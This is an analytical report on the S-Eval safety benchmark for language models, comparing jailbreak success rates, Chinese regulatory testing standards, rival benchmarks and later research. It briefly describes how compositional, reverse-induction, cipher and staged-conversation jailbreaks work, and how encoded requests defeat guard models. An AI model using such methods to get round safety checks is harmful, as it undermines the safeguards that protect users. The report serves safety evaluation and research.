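The table gives two measures of attack success. The first is the average success rate over all ten attack methods. The second, which Yuan and colleagues call the adaptive attack, counts an attack as successful if at least one of the ten attack prompts made from a request draws a harmful answer. The table compares both with the share of harmful answers to plain requests. All results are for English prompts.

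| Model | Plain requests (%) | Average attack (%) | At least one of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 30.9 | 16.9 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 22.8 | 21.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.0 | 32.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.0 | 33.2 | 95.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 14.9 | 34.4 | 97.0 |
| ErnieBot-4.0 | 12.4 | 46.4 | 99.9 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 28.5 | 48.2 | 99.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 99.9 |

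(In their text, Yuan and colleagues give LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's average as 21.77%. That is LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's figure, and the ten separate results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct do average 16.90%.)

Seven of the 17 models gave harmful answers less often under the average attack than in response to plain requests, and so did GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo in Chinese. (The researchers' attack table makes Gemini-1.0-Pro appear to do the same in Chinese, but it mistakenly lists the model's safety score of 53.9% as its failure rate, which should be 46.1%.) One likely reason is that well-known jailbreaks have recognizable forms, which developers can train models to refuse. For example, Chain of Utterances, an attack that stages a conversation between a harmful chatbot and an obliging one, never worked on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in English, while the same requests in plain words worked 31% of the time.

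ErnieBot-4.0, by contrast, was the safest model on plain English requests but did slightly worse than average under attack. The Chain of Utterances attack succeeded against it 2% of the time in Chinese and 97% in English. Yuan and colleagues think its outer filter fails to detect the attack in English.

The most effective method, the compositional attack, hides a harmful instruction inside an innocent task, such as writing. It worked 85% of the time in Chinese and 74% in English. Reverse induction, in which the user pretends to want to avoid something harmful, came second at 74% and 64%. Ciphers were the least effective, at 7% and 6%.

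Cipher attacks succeeded more often on more capable models, presumably because a model has to decode a request before it can answer it. In English, their success rate rose from 0.1% on Qwen-14B-Chat to 7.2% on Qwen-72B-Chat, and from 6.3% to 14.4% between the two LLaMA-3 models. This is good evidence that a model's skills can advance beyond what its safety training covers, so a low success rate on an older model doesn't guarantee a low rate on its successor.

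For most models, more than 90% of requests succeeded with at least one of the ten attacks. The only exceptions were LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat in English. An attacker can try many methods and needs only one to succeed, so this measure is closer to the real danger than the average.

It is also very sensitive to grading errors, because one false alarm among ten answers is enough to count as a successful attack. If the critique model wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe answers, as it did in its English validation test, and its errors were independent, a model that gave only safe answers would appear to fail on 55% of requests. The real effect is probably smaller. The critique model flagged none of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's 1,000 answers to Chain of Utterances, which suggests that it rarely flags a flat refusal as harmful.

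Because attack prompts can confuse the critique model, Yuan and colleagues also gave it the original plain request alongside the answer to the disguised one. This keeps the jailbreak from misleading the critique model, but the model can misjudge an answer that makes sense only as a reply to the disguised version. For instance, if the disguised prompt asks which websites to avoid, the critique model may mistake a list of warnings for a list of recommendations.

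### Newer results

The researchers updated their public ranking, IS2Lab's *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024), in October 2025 with results for newer models. One entry from August 2025, an open model that reasons before it answers, has a safety score of 91.2%, which is higher than any model's score in the original experiments in either language. It scored 90.6% on Crimes and Illegal Activities, 94% on Ethics and Morality and 95.8% on Extremism, but only 80.8% on Inappropriate Suggestions.

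A score this high leaves little room for S-Eval's plain requests to separate good models from better ones. The researchers had the same complaint about AdvBench. Grading errors also matter more. The original critique model's false alarms alone could explain about half of the remaining 8.8% if the test was in Chinese, and most of that 8.8% if the test was in English.

The attack results on the leaderboard all date from May 2024. They do not show whether newer models resist the ten jailbreaks any better, or how well any model resists methods that attackers have invented since.

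The 2026 journal extension, in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, tests 29 models, studies how reasoning affects safety, and introduces a protection method called constitutional defense. In AI, a constitution is a set of written principles for a model to follow. According to the abstract, the defense applies different safety constraints to different risks in a "non-intrusive" way, which presumably means without retraining the model. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the article, describes the defense as a two-stage mechanism whose principles a company can adapt to its needs.

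The abstract states that the defence can "effectively mitigate the safety risks" but gives no figures. A developer would also need to know whether the defence makes a model refuse more harmless questions.

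## Where does S-Eval fit in Chinese safety testing, and who uses it?

Chatbot developers in China face three kinds of safety test. The government sets requirements for services open to the public, state-linked institutes test models and publish some of the results, and universities and companies release research benchmarks. S-Eval is a research benchmark, and no regulator is known to have adopted it.

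### What the government requires

Before a company in China opens a generative AI service to the public, it has to assess the service's safety and file with the authorities. The current national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, based it on a technical document from February 2024. The final version came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is more detailed than the May 2024 draft, which is available in English translation.

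The letter T marks a recommended standard, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it, but they have a strong reason to because its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process.

The drafting organisations include Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud, along with competitors such as Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. One of the main drafters is named Ren Kui, almost certainly the Zhejiang University professor who co-authored S-Eval. This link does not give S-Eval official status, and the two lists of risks differ a good deal.

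The standard lists 31 risks in five classes. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month. The table shows the minimum number of questions for each class, based on the minimum for each risk. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can choose how to distribute the rest.

| Class in the standard | Risks | Minimum questions | Closest match in S-Eval |
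|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | 400 | Extremism; pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Bias and discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Commercial secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Physical and Mental Health; defamation; personal privacy |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine and finance | 2 | 40 | Inappropriate Suggestions |

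The biggest difference is in political content. The standard's first class of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism and spreading false information. None of S-Eval's 25 second-level categories is about subversion or the national image. Some prompts about separatism or unrest may come under Social Disruption, a branch of Extremism with 366 prompts per language. A company that relied on S-Eval alone would have little evidence on the risks that the standard lists first. The omission matters much less outside China, where few developers would count criticism of the Chinese government as a safety failure.

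S-Eval covers crime in far more detail than the standard, with 32 end points for crime and cybersecurity. The standard has no separate entries for drugs, weapons or hacking, which would presumably count as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The two lists are closer on discrimination. Both cover ethnicity or race, religion, region, gender and occupation, but only the standard includes nationality, age and health, and only S-Eval includes sexual orientation and appearance.

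To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks at least 90% of the time. Assessors check this once by hand and once with software, each time on at least 1,000 questions from the bank. S-Eval's safety score is a similar measure on a sample of the same size, and ErnieBot-4.0, the safest model in its original Chinese test, scored 79.7%. That score can't be compared directly with the 90% threshold, because S-Eval discarded the prompts that models nearly always answered safely. The standard doesn't specify how difficult the questions must be, so a company could reach 90% with fairly easy ones.

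The standard also covers needless refusals, which S-Eval doesn't test. Assessors ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

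S-Eval is more demanding than the standard on jailbreaks. Under the standard, companies should monitor user input for malicious attacks, but the procedure for testing a model's answers doesn't require disguised requests.

### Tests by state-linked institutes

The best-known official tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with an alliance of AI companies. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, the benchmark involves more than 30 organisations and has over a million test items, about five times as many as S-Eval. CAICT's benchmark uses more than 20 attack methods and covers over 30 types of risk.

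In July 2025, CAICT published results for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four GLM models from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The results are mostly anonymous, but at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high, because only four models were rated lower.

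These ratings can't be used to check Qwen's S-Eval scores, because CAICT was testing how safely the models write code. CAICT says its test has more than 15,000 items, built from pieces of real open-source projects, and covers nine programming languages and 13 attack methods. The closest part of S-Eval is its malicious code category, which has 313 base risk prompts in Chinese and 313 in English.

CAICT has also tested how models respond to harmful requests. ChinAI reports that CAICT found attacks raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%, tripling it. But S-Eval's attacks made several models less likely to give a harmful answer than plain requests did. The difference may come from the model or from the attacks, but outsiders can't check because CAICT doesn't name the model. S-Eval's results are easier to check because it names the models it scores and makes its prompts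 public.

CAICT scheduled its 2026 tests for June and July and invited companies to register. It planned to issue certificates and publish results. The programme had grown to include AI smartphones, development platforms and tools that use AI agents for security work.

Other state-linked bodies have started their own projects. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the industry ministry leads, has recruited companies to help build another safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. In May 2026, the national computer emergency response team announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of several government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).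 Both bodies also helped draft the national standard.

The number of overlapping projects suggests that no test has become the accepted standard. In its report, CAICT complains that the industry has no authoritative common benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. It thanks Alibaba for its support but doesn't mention S-Eval.

### Other research benchmarks

S-Eval also has several academic rivals. Yuan and colleagues compared it with SafetyPrompts and Flames, among other benchmarks. Other rivals include SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, and JailBench, a newer set of harmful Chinese questions strengthened with jailbreaks.

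| Benchmark | Institutions | Format | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | Tsinghua University | Multiple choice, Chinese and English | Whether a model can pick out the safe option |
| SafetyPrompts | Tsinghua University | Open questions, Chinese | How a model answers in 8 scenarios and under 6 types of attack |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University | Open questions written by hand, Chinese | How a model handles subtle traps |
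| JailBench | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Open questions with jailbreaks, Chinese | How well a model resists jailbreaks in Chinese |
| S-Eval | Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Open questions, each with ten jailbreak versions, Chinese and English | How each jailbreak changes a model's response to the same request |

Multiple-choice tests such as SafetyBench are cheap to run and avoid the grading errors that affect S-Eval, because each question has a fixed answer. But a model that recognises the safe option may still write something dangerous when a user asks for it, so SafetyBench is better at testing what a model knows about safety than how it behaves.

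S-Eval adds a matched design, which lets a developer compare a model's answers to the same request in plain and disguised form, and often in both Chinese and English. For a Chinese-only product, Flames is a useful complement because people wrote its prompts, which therefore don't share the patterns of a single prompt-writing model.

### Use at Alibaba

Yuan and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses S-Eval to test several models that serve millions of users. The partner is presumably Alibaba, which employs some of the researchers. They don't say which models it tests, how often it runs the test or whether a poor score has ever delayed a release. S-Eval is therefore probably in practical use, but their account gives no evidence that it has made any product safer.

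*Model Governance*, a page on Alibaba's website, lists safety evaluation as one phase of development but doesn't name S-Eval. The page also prohibits certain uses of Qwen, including human trafficking and spreading disinformation. S-Eval's taxonomy has no entry for either, so Alibaba would need other tests to check how well Qwen follows the company's rules.

### Can Alibaba fairly test its own models?

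Alibaba has a commercial interest in Qwen looking safe, and it helped to choose the risks, write the prompts and build the critique model that grades the answers. Because the critique model is a version of Qwen and was validated only on a Qwen model's answers, it may grade Qwen's style of answer more accurately than a competitor's. Alibaba could also use S-Eval prompts in Qwen's safety training, which would raise Qwen's scores without making it equally safe on other prompts. There is no evidence that it has done so, and any developer could do the same with the public prompts.

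In the original results, Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0 came first in both languages, and two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models also beat every Qwen model in English. Crude favouritism towards Qwen therefore seems unlikely, though a smaller bias could still have raised its scores by a few points.

Results from other researchers are more persuasive. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran S-Eval on several newer models. They work at Qiyuan Tech, a Beijing company with ties to the security firm 360. Three grading models, Alibaba's Octopus and Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, voted on whether each answer was safe. Alibaba's models scored below those from OpenAI and DeepSeek, even though Alibaba had built two of the three graders.

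| Model | Developer | Safe answers, plain requests (%) | Safe answers, attack prompts (%) | Combined score, plain | Combined score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | Qiyuan Tech | 98.2 | 91.9 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 97.0 | 92.2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 89.0 | 73.0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 84.1 | 68.0 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 80.9 | 57.6 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

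The combined score partly makes up for S-Eval's failure to measure usefulness. Two language models rate how helpful each answer is, from 0 to 1. The rating is positive if the answer is safe and negative if it is unsafe, and the combined score is the average. A bare refusal scores almost nothing, while a safe answer that explains the danger or suggests a legitimate alternative scores higher.

This changes the ranking on plain requests, where gpt-oss-120b gave far more safe answers than Qwen3-235B but got a lower combined score because its answers were less helpful. On attack prompts, gpt-oss-120b stayed ahead because Qwen3-235B gave too many harmful answers for its helpfulness to compensate. A developer who looked only at S-Eval's safety score would miss this trade-off.

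PACT is the researchers' own system, so they have a conflict of interest too. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to identify the type of risk in a request before deciding whether to comply, redirect the user or refuse. The model's share of safe answers rose from 80.9% to 98.2% on plain requests and from 57.6% to 91.9% on attacks. The gain on attacks is more informative because plain requests left less room for improvement.

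### What outsiders can download

By October 2024, Yuan and colleagues had counted about 2,000 downloads of S-Eval across several platforms. Anyone can now get all 220,000 prompts or one of three smaller sets. The public prompts are deliberately mild, so if the paper's experiments used harsher ones, a model tested on the public set would look safer than it would have in the paper. Using an independent test to place a new model in the paper's ranking is therefore unwise.

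For more than a year, outsiders could download the prompts but not the model that graded the answers. The team invited people who wanted automatic grading to contact them, which was awkward for companies testing unreleased products. Someone complained about the missing grader in January 2025, and the release of Octopus that October largely resolved the complaint. But Octopus isn't the critique model from the paper, so it can't reproduce the original scores exactly.

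S-Eval's terms of use are confusing. The prompts carry a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) that lets people share and adapt them for non-commercial purposes, as long as they give credit and use the same licence for adaptations. But a disclaimer on the project page restricts S-Eval to academic research and forbids modifying or distributing it without permission. A company that wants to use it on a commercial chatbot should ask for permission first.

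### Use by other researchers

Some researchers use S-Eval's prompts to build other benchmarks. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for guard models, which check prompts and answers for harmful content. The team, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, took harmful prompts from S-Eval and harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Four reasoning models, two of them altered to remove their tendency to refuse, responded to the prompts. Three other models then labelled each prompt, answer and chain of reasoning as safe or unsafe by majority vote.

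Octopus came fifth of the 18 guard models on final answers, with an F1 score of 82.5. The best, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 86.1. Five of S-Eval's authors also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, so Alibaba's researchers already seem to have a better grader than the one they released for S-Eval. Both scores may be inflated, because Octopus was trained on S-Eval prompts and YuFeng-XGuard's developers knew those prompts well.

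Wu and colleagues also found that when the user's request was in a cipher or another encoding, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on final answers fell to 35.2, and that of PolyGuard-8B, another leading guard model, fell to 29.9. The guard models received only the encoded request, while Yuan and colleagues gave their critique model the original plain request, which should avoid much of this problem. Developers who use another model to grade answers to S-Eval's attack prompts would be wise to do the same.

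In their comparison with eight earlier benchmarks, Wu and colleagues credit only S-Eval with a diverse set of attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, from the Indian technology company Infosys, names S-Eval as one of five benchmarks that researchers use to probe language models for weaknesses. It also recommends S-Eval for industrial and compliance work. The detailed taxonomy could help a company plan its tests, but the recommendation does not account for the ban on commercial use. A company preparing to file in China would also have to write its own questions on politics and needless refusals.
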